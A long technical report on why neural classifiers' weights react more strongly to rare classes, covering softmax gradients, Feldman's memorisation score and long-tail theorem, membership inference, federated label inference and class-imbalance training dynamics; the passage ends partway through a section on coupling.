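# Class frequency, gradient sensitivity and the memorisation of minority classes in neural networks

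## Background: gradients, rare classes and how memorisation is measured

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, chickens and dogs, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. Training data are usually uneven, with thousands of examples of some classes and a few dozen of others. If a trained classifier is trained briefly on a few new pictures from a class it saw often, its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) barely change, but they change much more if the pictures come from a class it saw rarely. The size of this change is the model's class sensitivity, and it is regular enough that Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022) used it in *PPA* to infer which classes dominate a private dataset.

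A related observation is that a trained model tends to depend more on each training example from a rare class than on each one from a common class. Whether this is the same fact as the observation about new examples depends on how training changes weights, what "rare" means, and how one measures memorisation.

### How a training example moves the weights

A neural network classifier computes one score per class for each input. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a picture with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to 13.09, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

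Training also needs a measure of how wrong the model is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37, and if it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

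Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to bring the loss down:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × sum of the gradients over a batch of examples

An example's gradient determines the direction and size of the weight change it produces. The update subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small constant called the learning rate, because the gradient points towards higher loss. The calculation starts at the output, where the loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, minus the score of the correct class. Differentiating the first term with respect to the scores gives the softmax probabilities, and differentiating the second subtracts 1 at the correct class. The gradient at the output scores is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class.

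| Class | Score | Probability | Gradient if the picture shows a chicken | Gradient if it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

Training raises a score whose gradient entry is negative and lowers one whose entry is positive. The residual error is one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. The entry for the correct class is the negative of this error, and the entries for the wrong classes add up to the error itself. The residual error is 0.31 for the chicken and 0.90 for the dog, so the dog's correct-class entry is nearly three times as large in magnitude. The chicken still produces a gradient even though the model already classifies it correctly, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model's confidence in the correct label grows.

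The chain rule gives the gradient for each weight by multiplying the residual error by the weight's effect on the scores. In a single-layer network, that effect is the value of the input feature attached to the weight. In a deep network, it depends on the whole input and on every layer in between, so two examples with the same residual error can change the weights by different amounts. Residual error therefore accounts for a large part of class sensitivity, but not all of it.

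The part of an update that one class contributes is its class share. Because the update sums over a batch, a class can have a large share simply because it has many examples in the batch. Suppose a batch holds fifty birds and two aeroplanes, and each aeroplane's gradient is five times as large as each bird's. If the gradients within each class point in the same direction, the birds still contribute five times as much in total as the aeroplanes. A minority class can therefore have a high class sensitivity and a small class share.

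### Rare classes and rare examples

The class count is the number of training examples with a given label, and the class frequency is their share of the dataset. A minority class has far fewer examples than the other classes. One label can cover varied images, and *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the example of "bird", which includes many species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A group of similar examples within a class is called a subpopulation. Datasets annotated finely enough to check have a long tail, meaning that a few subpopulations are large and a great many are tiny, but the tiny ones together make up a substantial part of the data.

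Some subpopulations have exactly one member in the training set, called a singleton. Singletons can be common. Feldman works with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples would be singletons. Subpopulations are hard to count in a real dataset because they depend on the features the network uses and may not match any category a person would name.

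A minority class is different from a rare subpopulation. A minority class might consist of forty nearly identical pictures of one road sign, while a class with ten thousand examples can contain hundreds that are each unlike any other. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes imbalance between classes from valid but atypical examples within a class, and both from noise such as wrong labels. It criticises existing work for failing to separate atypical examples from noise. An experiment that varies only the number of examples in a class, without controlling how varied those examples are, cannot show which kind of rarity caused the result.

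### The memorisation score

In everyday speech a model memorises something when it stores it. Feldman's definition is narrower and easier to test. Take a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *S*, and the example numbered *i* in it, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*. Then

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[model trained on *S* labels *xᵢ* as *yᵢ*] − Pr[model trained on *S* without example *i* labels *xᵢ* as *yᵢ*]

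The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. If 99% of training runs label a typical picture of a robin correctly when it is in the training data and 98% do so when it is absent, its memorisation score is 0.01. A picture of a cat mislabelled "dog" might be classified as "dog" in 95% of runs that include it and 2% of runs that don't, for a score of 0.93. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

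Two properties of the score matter for minority classes. It falls to about zero if the dataset contains a duplicate of the example, because the model can learn the label from the duplicate. It also concerns only the label, so a high score does not mean that anyone could recover the picture from the weights.

Computing the score exactly would mean retraining many times without each example in turn, which takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. Each run therefore contributes to the estimate for every example. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each for two smaller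 image datasets. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. These estimates can differ from the exact scores. An example with one near-duplicate in the full dataset will lack that duplicate in roughly three runs out of ten, so its estimated score can exceed the exact one.

Memorisation in this sense is close to overfitting, and people often equate the two, but Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, make a good case that they are distinct. The generalisation gap is accuracy on training data minus accuracy on new data. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals this gap in expectation, so a classifier with a wide gap must have memorised many labels. But the gap is an average, so we cannot tell from it which examples a model memorised. Overfitting also means that performance on new data gets worse as training goes on, whereas memorising particular examples can improve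 it.

The memorisation score also applies to language models, although "memorisation" there usually suggests reciting training text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition of this score, *counterfactual memorisation*, as the difference in accuracy on a text between models that trained on it and models that did not. Verbatim output is neither necessary nor sufficient for memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested how often a language model completed Wikipedia passages word for word. On ten-token endings (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it. The matches from outside came from predictable prose. Conversely, for some books, a passage could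 be provably more likely than comparable unseen text, and so count as memorised, even though its probability was far too small for anyone ever to see it in the output. A classifier outputs only class probabilities, so it has no text to recite.

### Membership inference

Researchers can measure memorisation by retraining thousands of models. They can also use membership inference, which tests whether a model's behaviour reveals that a particular record was in its training data. Privacy researchers study membership inference as a threat, because the fact that someone is in a dataset of patients can itself be sensitive. This report uses it as evidence about what a model retains.

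Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest test guesses that a record was a member of the training set if its loss is low. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The test was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because easy pictures have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

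Their own method, the likelihood-ratio test (LiRA), corrects for this by setting a separate baseline for each record. It uses a set of comparison models, half of them trained with the record and half without it. The confidence that each group assigns to the correct label forms a bell curve, and the test compares how likely the confidence of the model in question is under each curve. The curves nearly coincide for an easy, typical record, so the test provides little evidence, but they can lie far apart for an odd one.

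LiRA and the memorisation score both compare models trained with and without a record. The memorisation score depends only on whether the predicted label changes, while LiRA uses any shift in confidence. If every model labels a record correctly, its memorisation score is zero, but LiRA may still detect it if training on it raised the confidence from 0.90 to 0.999. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives an idea of how far the two measures can differ. Its baseline CIFAR-10 models had a generalisation gap of about six percentage points, yet their average loss on new data was 71 times their average loss on training data.

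Average accuracy can hide how much harm an attack does. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. The two have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. They therefore report the true positive rate (the share of members that the test correctly flags) at a fixed, low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags). On CIFAR-10, their attack reached a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple loss test had a true positive rate of zero at the same false positive rate.

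Such figures depend on the training recipe as much as on the data. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 test, they got 10.3% with the original recipe, 2.7% after adding stronger measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when the models also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also point out that members are usually a small part of any real population. Assuming that only 1% of the candidates were members, about two in three positive verdicts on the better-regularised models were correct, though this varied widely between models.

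### Federated learning and differential privacy

In most deployments an outsider sees only a model's outputs. Federated learning exposes more, because participants, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data but send model updates to a server. *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the server sends the current model to some of the participants, each trains it further on local data and returns the result, and the server averages the results into a new shared model. The average usually gives more weight to participants with more data.

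*Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that the server in federated learning normally receives each participant's model unencrypted, so it can examine one participant's update before averaging it with the others. Each participant's data are also likely to be imbalanced, because a shop or a hospital sees its own mix of cases. Federated learning is therefore the natural setting for label distribution inference, the attempt to estimate the class frequencies of a private dataset from a model or its updates.

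Differential privacy, the main formal protection, limits how much any one record can change the result of training. In its basic form, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Practical versions also allow a small additional slack. The usual implementation clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise to the sum. The guarantee also limits an example's memorisation score. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so models that label an example correctly 10% of the time when trained without it can do so at most about 27% of the time when trained with it, and its score cannot exceed about 0.17. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) describes membership inference and differential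 privacy as complementary, because a successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks and the formal guarantee gives an upper bound.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation of the rare class's effect on the weights is that the model has under-learned the class. With few examples to correct it, the model keeps a high residual error on that class, so new examples produce large gradients. Another explanation is that the model must memorise rare cases to be accurate, because their labels cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. Feldman proved a theorem about long-tailed data that supports this claim. A third explanation, the dilution account, is that each example has less influence as the number of examples in its class grows. Tobaben and colleagues develop this account for fine-tuned image classifiers.

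These can all be true at once, but they have different implications for particular cases. A large gradient on a new picture might mean that the model has memorised the few earlier ones, or that it learned very little from them. Adding forty near-copies to a minority class should help if the class count matters, but should help the class's singletons much less if distinctiveness matters instead. Suppressing memorisation should reduce accuracy on rare cases if memorising them was necessary, and have little effect if it was a by-product of the training recipe. A server that watches updates can infer class frequencies from them only to the extent that frequency, rather than the difficulty or variety of a class, determines the size of the gradients.

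## The view that a rare class is under-learned

The under-learning view explains class sensitivity by high residual error alone, without a separate mechanism for storing rare examples. Its strongest support is an arithmetic result that holds for any softmax classifier that has finished training on cross-entropy loss.

### The balance at the end of training

Most classifiers add a constant, the output bias, to each class's score. The constant is the same for every input, so its gradient for class *c* is simply the gradient at the score: the probability of *c*, minus 1 if the example belongs to *c*. Training comes to rest at a stationary point, where the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. For the bias of class *c*, this means

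sum of (1 − probability of *c*) over examples in *c* = sum of (probability of *c*) over all other examples

The left-hand side is the total residual error inside the class. The right-hand side is the stray probability, which the model wrongly gives to *c* on everything else. Dividing both sides by the class count gives

mean residual error in *c* = stray probability given to *c* ÷ class count of *c*

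If a network wrongly assigns the same total probability to two classes, and one has a tenth as many examples, that class's mean residual error is ten times as high. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) derived this relationship for deep networks in *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses*. It holds whatever the layers below the output, provided that training doesn't penalise large biases.

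The balance is much stricter with only two classes. Any probability wrongly assigned to one class is residual error for the other, so both classes must have the same total residual error, and each class's mean residual error is inversely proportional to its number of examples. Li and colleagues work through a case with ten majority examples for every minority example, where the minority's mean residual error is ten times the majority's. If the model gives majority examples an average probability of 0.98 for their correct label, the minority average must be 0.80. If the majority average is 0.92, the minority average is only 0.20, and the model misclassifies most of the minority.

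In simulations with 10,000 points in one class and 1,000 in the other, the ratio averaged 10.05 for logistic regression and 10.12 for a small neural network over 100 runs. Weighting the loss to cancel the imbalance reduced the ratio to 1.00 and 1.01. The ratio therefore depends on the total weight each class carries in the loss, and the number of points in a class matters because it normally sets that weight.

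The two-class result extends beyond the bias. At a stationary point the weights have stopped moving, so the summed gradients of the two classes must cancel for every weight in the network. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, point out that the average minority gradient must then be longer than the average majority gradient by a factor of roughly the imbalance ratio, unless both are exactly zero. This is very nearly a prediction of class sensitivity, and it doesn't require the two classes to be equally hard or equally varied.

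The constraint is looser with more classes, because the model can distribute its errors in many ways. A class's mean residual error is the total probability wrongly assigned to that class divided by its number of examples, and the number of examples doesn't determine that total. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 cats, 5,000 dogs and 50 stop signs. If the model often confuses cats with dogs, the probabilities wrongly assigned to "cat" might sum to 500, for a mean residual error of 0.10. Hardly any other images look like stop signs, so the sum for that class might be 0.5, for a mean of 0.01. The rare class then has the lower residual error.

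Real training also tends to stop before the gradients reach zero. This matters to insurers, whose total predicted claims should match the total observed. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) describes early stopping as a well-known cause of biased predictions, and rescales its network's output to restore the match. The mismatch may be small in practice, since bias terms adjust quickly. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that, in a two-class linear model, the bias term moves early from any starting point to the value at which the two classes' total errors cancel, while the other weights are still changing.

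### A model that predicts only the class frequencies

The simplest classifier that satisfies the balance ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies. If a class makes up a share *s* of the data, the classifier gives it probability *s*, so each example of that class has a residual error of 1 − *s*. In a set of 6,000 images split 10 to 90, each of the 600 minority images has a residual error of 0.9 and each of the 5,400 majority images has one of 0.1, so the total for each class is 540. Each minority image contributes nine times as much to the update as each majority image, but the two classes contribute equally overall.

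In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained linear networks and small image classifiers. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output to every input, and this output approached the average label. The researchers proved that linear networks with bias terms must go through this phase first. Gradient descent learns the strongest regularities in the data fastest, and a bias term strengthens the one regularity that all the examples share. Networks without bias terms can go through the same phase if their inputs are similar enough. People trained on a similar category task over three days also went through it.

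The frequency-predicting model also spreads probability over the wrong classes in proportion to their frequency. If three classes have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, an example of the middle class produces an output gradient of 0.6 for the common class, −0.7 for its own class and 0.1 for the rare class. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning*, state a similar theorem for trained networks. If a network has learned from imbalanced data, an example from a third class produces larger gradients in the output weights of a majority class than in those of a minority class, assuming that the example resembles both equally. The output weights of a rare class therefore receive large gradients from its own examples and small ones from other classes' examples. An analysis of a single class's weights has to separate these two effects.

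### Measurements of class sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues compute class sensitivity as

*S* = Σ |(θ − θ′) ÷ α|

where θ stands for the weights before the brief retraining on one class, θ′ for the weights afterwards and α for the learning rate. The sum runs over the weights. Dividing by the learning rate turns the weight change back into a gradient, so for a single retraining step *S* is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Over several steps it measures their net effect.

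Their cleanest experiment trained nine binary classifiers on the same two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Each classifier trained on 6,000 images, and the ratio of the two classes ranged from 1:9 to 9:1. Sensitivity to each class fell as the number of training images in that class rose. A difference in difficulty between the classes can't explain this trend, because each class was the rarer one in some of the classifiers.

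The shape of that fall is less clear from their account. In the introduction they call sensitivity "inversely proportional" to class count, but where they report the nine classifiers they call it "linearly related". These are different curves:

| Share of the class | Residual error if the model predicts frequencies (1 − *s*) | Inverse proportion, scaled to agree at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
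| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The curves agree at both ends and differ only for the classifiers in between. The frequency-predicting model gives a straight line, which matches the relation Zhou and colleagues report from the experiment. The balance alone is compatible with either curve, because it determines only the ratio between the two classes within one model, which is the same on both curves at every share.

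The nine classifiers probably used their inputs, because telling two handwritten digits apart is easy and a network trained on 6,000 images should do far better than guessing from class frequencies. A straight line would still appear if training had shrunk every residual error by about the same factor. An inverse curve would appear if each classifier ended with the same total residual error whatever its class ratio. Sensitivity depends on more than residual error, so its curve need not match that of the residual errors.

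Zhou and colleagues also trained two ten-class models on 6,000 images each, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. One class made up 50% of the data, another 2%, and the other eight 6% each. In both models, the 50% class had the lowest sensitivity and the 2% class the highest. In 36 randomly chosen neurons from the last convolutional layer, the changes were much smaller after retraining on the majority class than after retraining on the minority class.

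The MNIST result is weaker than it looks because the majority class, the digit 1, is easy to recognise and the minority class, the digit 8, is harder. The CIFAR-10 result has the opposite bias. Its majority class was birds, usually among the harder classes, and its minority class was aeroplanes, usually an easier one. The order was still the same, so frequency seems to have outweighed difficulty at a class ratio of 25 to 1. The frequency-predicting model also predicts this order, with residual errors of 0.50, 0.94 and 0.98, but it predicts hardly any difference between the 6% classes and the 2% class. A large gap between their errors would be evidence against that model and for one that has learned the common classes well and the rarest one badly.

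### Why the minority falls behind during training

The balance describes the end of training, but a rare class can stay under-learned for a long time before then. In a simple softmax model with many classes, the gradient that a class's examples contribute to its own output weights is roughly the class's frequency times its residual error times its average input. At the start, all classes have about the same residual error, so the majority's gradient is larger in proportion to its frequency. The minority's gradient matches it only when the majority's residual error has fallen by a factor of about the imbalance ratio.

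Neural network researchers have known about the resulting delay for decades. *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets* (Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues, technical report 1991, journal article 1993) analysed the first step of training in a two-class network with one hidden layer. If all inputs are positive, every example of one class pushes a given weight up and every example of the other pushes it down. The summed gradients of the two classes therefore point more than 90 degrees apart, and their expected lengths are proportional to the class counts. The combined gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the majority's, so the first step reduces the majority's error and increases the minority's.

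The minority's error then falls very slowly because these networks used squared error on an output *z* between 0 and 1, which puts a factor of *z*(1 − *z*) in the gradient. When the network is confidently wrong, *z* is close to 0 or 1 and this factor nearly vanishes, so the worst-classified examples produce almost no gradient. Cross-entropy has no such factor at the output. High residual error and a large gradient go together in modern classifiers partly because of the loss they train on, so the under-learning view can't assume that the least-learned examples always produce the largest gradients. Anand and colleagues sped up learning by about a factor of ten by moving the weights in a direction halfway between the two classes' gradients, which supports their diagnosis.

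Francazi and colleagues call the early loss of accuracy the minority initial drop, and give the condition for avoiding it. A small step reduces the minority's loss only if

1 + *C* × cos(angle between the two class gradients) > 0

where *C* is the length of the majority's summed gradient divided by the length of the minority's. If the lengths are equal, almost any angle will do. If *C* is 60, the angle can't exceed about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the minority worse. In their experiment with a 60:1 imbalance, the network came to classify all of the majority correctly and none of the minority within the first epoch (one pass through the training data). When they rescaled the two class gradients to equal length, the drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the network had already overtaken the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

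Making the class gradients equal in length corrected for the minority's weak signal, but it did not prevent the drop when each step used a small random batch. Such a batch may contain only one or two minority examples, so their average gradient is a noisy estimate of what would help the class as a whole. Drawing the same number of examples from each class for every batch prevented the drop.

The drop is easy to reproduce. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses four MNIST classes, two of them ten times as frequent as the other two. The two rarer classes' loss rises at first, and their accuracy improves only after 100 steps. With a reweighted loss, all four classes improve roughly together. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that minority accuracy on the training data falls to 0% before it recovers. A few of its datasets show little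 effect, and the paper links these exceptions to well-separated classes.

The delay can be considerable. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) cut one CIFAR-10 class from 5,000 images to 50 and left the other nine unchanged. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, classified almost none of those 50 training images correctly for about 60 epochs. Bachoc and colleagues also measured how long various networks took to reach 90% training accuracy, both overall and on the reduced class. The table gives the extra time needed for the reduced class as a percentage of the time for overall accuracy.

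| Network (number of weights) | 1% of the class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (543,000) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

By this measure, a ResNet-18 that reached 90% overall at epoch 20 would take until about epoch 78 to reach 90% on the rarest class. Larger networks tend to catch up sooner. The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 99% instead of 90%, the delay for the rarest class was between 34% and 70% across the seven networks tested.

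In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on only the majority class of a two-class dataset, where the minority made up about 3%, and then continued training on all the data. The second stage took 469 epochs on average but moved the weights by only about 0.6% of their overall size. A model that has learned a class can therefore have almost the same weights as one that has ignored it. Someone who stops training when overall accuracy looks good may well end up with a model that has ignored the minority.

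### Many rare classes, and the choice of optimiser

A class that makes up one in a hundred examples has little effect on the average loss, even if the model learns it slowly. The problem is harder in language models, where each possible next token is a class. There can be more than 100,000 of these classes, and the rare ones together make up a large part of the text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, made progress on all of them. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with persistently small gradients still change.

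To check that class frequency was responsible, one experiment kept MNIST's ten digit classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode stamped in the corner. Gradient descent fitted the original classes but made almost no progress on the new ones, which were half of the data. Another experiment used a linear model with inputs drawn at random, independently of the labels, so that no class was intrinsically harder than another. Gradient descent still fitted the rare classes more slowly.

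They also proved a rate for a stripped-down case in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features. If π is the frequency of a class and *t* is the training time, then under gradient descent with very small steps

loss of the class is proportional to 1 ÷ (π*t*)

When the loss is small, it is nearly equal to the residual error. So after long training in this setting, residual error is inversely proportional to class frequency, and a class with a tenth of the examples needs ten times as long to reach the same loss. Both descriptions used by Zhou and colleagues can therefore be derived from a model, the straight line from a network that has learned only the class frequencies and the inverse curve from one that has trained for a long time on this idealised problem.

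A companion theorem covers sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency. So if class sensitivity results from slow learning, it should be weaker in models trained with Adam than in models trained with plain gradient descent on the same data. An inexpensive experiment could test this.

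The evidence on Adam is mixed. In preliminary experiments with AdamW, a close variant, Bachoc and colleagues found that the minority needed a comparable relative amount of extra training. They measured how long a single small group took to reach a set accuracy, whereas Kunstner and colleagues tracked the training loss over thousands of rare classes. Adam may speed up learning for all classes, with the minority still learned last.

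Rarity is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a class to fall behind. Kunstner and colleagues note that gradient descent fits every class equally fast, however uneven the counts, if the examples are almost orthogonal, meaning that they share practically no features. Each example then changes its own part of the weights without interfering with the others. Francazi and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the class gradients governs learning, and that this ratio follows the class counts only at the beginning of training. Later, a difficult class can have the same effect as a rare one.

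Two papers support this qualification. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that the variance within a class is the main influence on which class the model learns first, although strong imbalance can reverse the order. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) formulates the problem for minorities that have no label of their own, such as a rare visual style inside one of several equally large classes. The gradients of such a subpopulation can be outweighed in the same way, and counting labels would not reveal it. The biases don't reliably reflect class frequency either. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) analyses a small network trained on equally large classes, where the class learned last ends up with the largest bias.

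### Training examples and new examples

The balance constrains only the training examples. A large network can fit nearly all of them, and both sides of the equation then approach zero. The ratio between the classes' errors may persist, but a mean residual error of 0.009 in the minority and 0.001 in the majority would hardly change the weights.

The arithmetic does not determine the residual error on new examples. Li and colleagues extend the balance to test data by assuming that the training data represent the true distribution well, which is reasonable for 5,000 pictures of birds but poor for forty. Suppose that the model with training errors of 0.009 and 0.001 has mean residual errors of 0.30 on new minority pictures and 0.02 on new majority pictures. The training balance still holds, but a new minority picture has more than thirty times the residual error of a training one. The generalisation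 gap, which equals the average memorisation score in expectation, can therefore be much wider for one class than for another.

This matters for the sensitivity measurements because, in Zhou and colleagues' method, the server retrains each user's model on pictures from outside that user's data. High sensitivity to new pictures could mean that the model had not yet learned the rare class, in which case it would also do badly on the rare pictures it trained on. It could equally mean that the model had fitted those pictures but learned little from them that applied to others. Their explanation, that the model generalises poorly to data it has seen little of, fits both. Their inference worked about as well after 20 epochs of local training as after one, which hints that unfinished training isn't the only cause, but the server replaces each user's model after every round, so no user's model trains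 for long without interruption. Retraining the same finished model on rare pictures it trained on and on new ones, then comparing the two sensitivities, would distinguish the two possibilities.

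## The view that rare cases must be memorised for accuracy

If a network has fitted its few rare pictures but learned little from them that applies to others, it has memorised their labels. Classical learning theory treats this as a fault, because fitting an odd or mislabelled example makes a model more complex, which should reduce its accuracy on new data by more than fitting that example improves it. A well-tuned training procedure should therefore leave such examples unfitted. In practice, image classifiers typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data, outliers included, even when their accuracy on new data is only 50–80%. Feldman explains this by the long tail. Some odd examples represent groups that will turn up again, but one example of each group isn't enough to identify which examples these are.

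### What a single example is worth

Suppose the data consist of many subpopulations, and a learner can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it. If the learner fits that first example and applies its label to the rest of the subpopulation, accuracy rises by the subpopulation's frequency. With *n* training examples, fitting a singleton (the only training example from its subpopulation) therefore raises accuracy by about 1/*n* if the subpopulation's frequency is about 1/*n*, but by practically nothing if the subpopulation makes up a billionth of the data.

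In one of Feldman's examples, 1,000 training examples are drawn from 500 groups that each make up a thousandth of the data and 500,000 groups that each make up a millionth, so each kind accounts for half of the data. The training set will contain about 500 singletons from the tiny groups and about 184 from the larger ones. A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the 500 with almost no loss of accuracy. A learner that didn't know the frequencies would have to memorise all 684 or risk losing the 18 percentage points of accuracy that come from the 184.

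Standard guarantees about accuracy on new data are a poor guide to whether a model should fit singletons. A guarantee that holds for any set of frequencies must also hold when every singleton is an outlier, and in that case fitting singletons does not improve accuracy.

### The theorem

Feldman's formal model draws each subpopulation's frequency at random from a list, called the prior, and rescales the frequencies to add up to one. It draws the correct labels separately, so a label carries no information about frequency. The learner sees *n* examples but not the frequencies, and its expected error is an average over all the problems that this process can generate. For every learning algorithm,

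expected error ≥ lowest achievable expected error + τ₁ × expected number of unfitted singletons

An unfitted singleton is one that the trained model labels wrongly. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible algorithm with the same *n* examples, which will still make mistakes on subpopulations it has never seen. The remaining factor is

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over the frequencies that the process generates. The chance that a subpopulation supplies exactly one of the *n* examples is *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹: one draw hits it, the other *n* − 1 miss it, and the hit can come at any of *n* positions. The *n* cancels out of the fraction. What remains is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared exactly once. In other words, τ₁ is the probability that a new example comes from the same subpopulation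 as a given singleton. In the example above, 184 of the 684 singletons come from groups with a frequency of 1/1,000, so τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000.

The proof depends on labels being independent of frequencies, so an algorithm can't confine its mistakes to the less frequent singletons, and each singleton it fails to fit adds τ₁ to its error on average. The best algorithm fits every example it has seen and gives each unseen subpopulation its most likely label. No other algorithm can do better on the unseen subpopulations, so it can't make up there for failing to fit a singleton. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

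τ₁ can be small even when a dataset has many singletons. Feldman also proves that if every subpopulation's frequency is either far below or far above 1/*n*, a learner can ignore every singleton with negligible loss of accuracy. The argument applies only when some groups are rare enough to appear once in the training data and common enough to appear again later.

So far the theorem concerns fitting. The link to memorisation follows from the definition of the memorisation score, which gives

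error on an example when it is in the training data = error when it is left out − memorisation score

If the other examples don't reveal a singleton's label, the model can fit that label only by memorising it. The label may be unpredictable in principle, or the pattern behind it may be too hard to compute.

Wrong labels change the calculation only slightly. Leaving a singleton unfitted reduces expected accuracy in proportion to the margin by which its given label is more likely to be correct than any other. As long as that margin exists, the best policy is to memorise the label, even though some memorised labels will be wrong. A mislabelled picture in a well-populated group is different because the model can infer the correct label from its neighbours.

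### The Zipf example

For the Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations, where about 17% of the 50,000 training examples are singletons, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of only 0.09/*n*, so the average singleton comes from a group about five times as common as the rarest. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets 90% of them wrong. Its extra error is then

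0.17*n* × 0.9 × 0.47/*n* ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this setting, so the guessing learner has one of about 22%. With two labels instead of ten, the extra error is about 4 points on top of 8.5%. "Necessary" in this theory therefore means necessary for nearly the best accuracy. A classifier that memorises nothing can still be right most of the time.

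### From identical examples to similar ones

The basic model treats each subpopulation as a single point that can recur exactly, but real photographs almost never recur exactly. Someone could therefore change a model's answers on only its training images without affecting its accuracy on new images. The theorem applies to real data only if a model's answer on a training image affects its answers on similar images, a property Feldman calls coupling.

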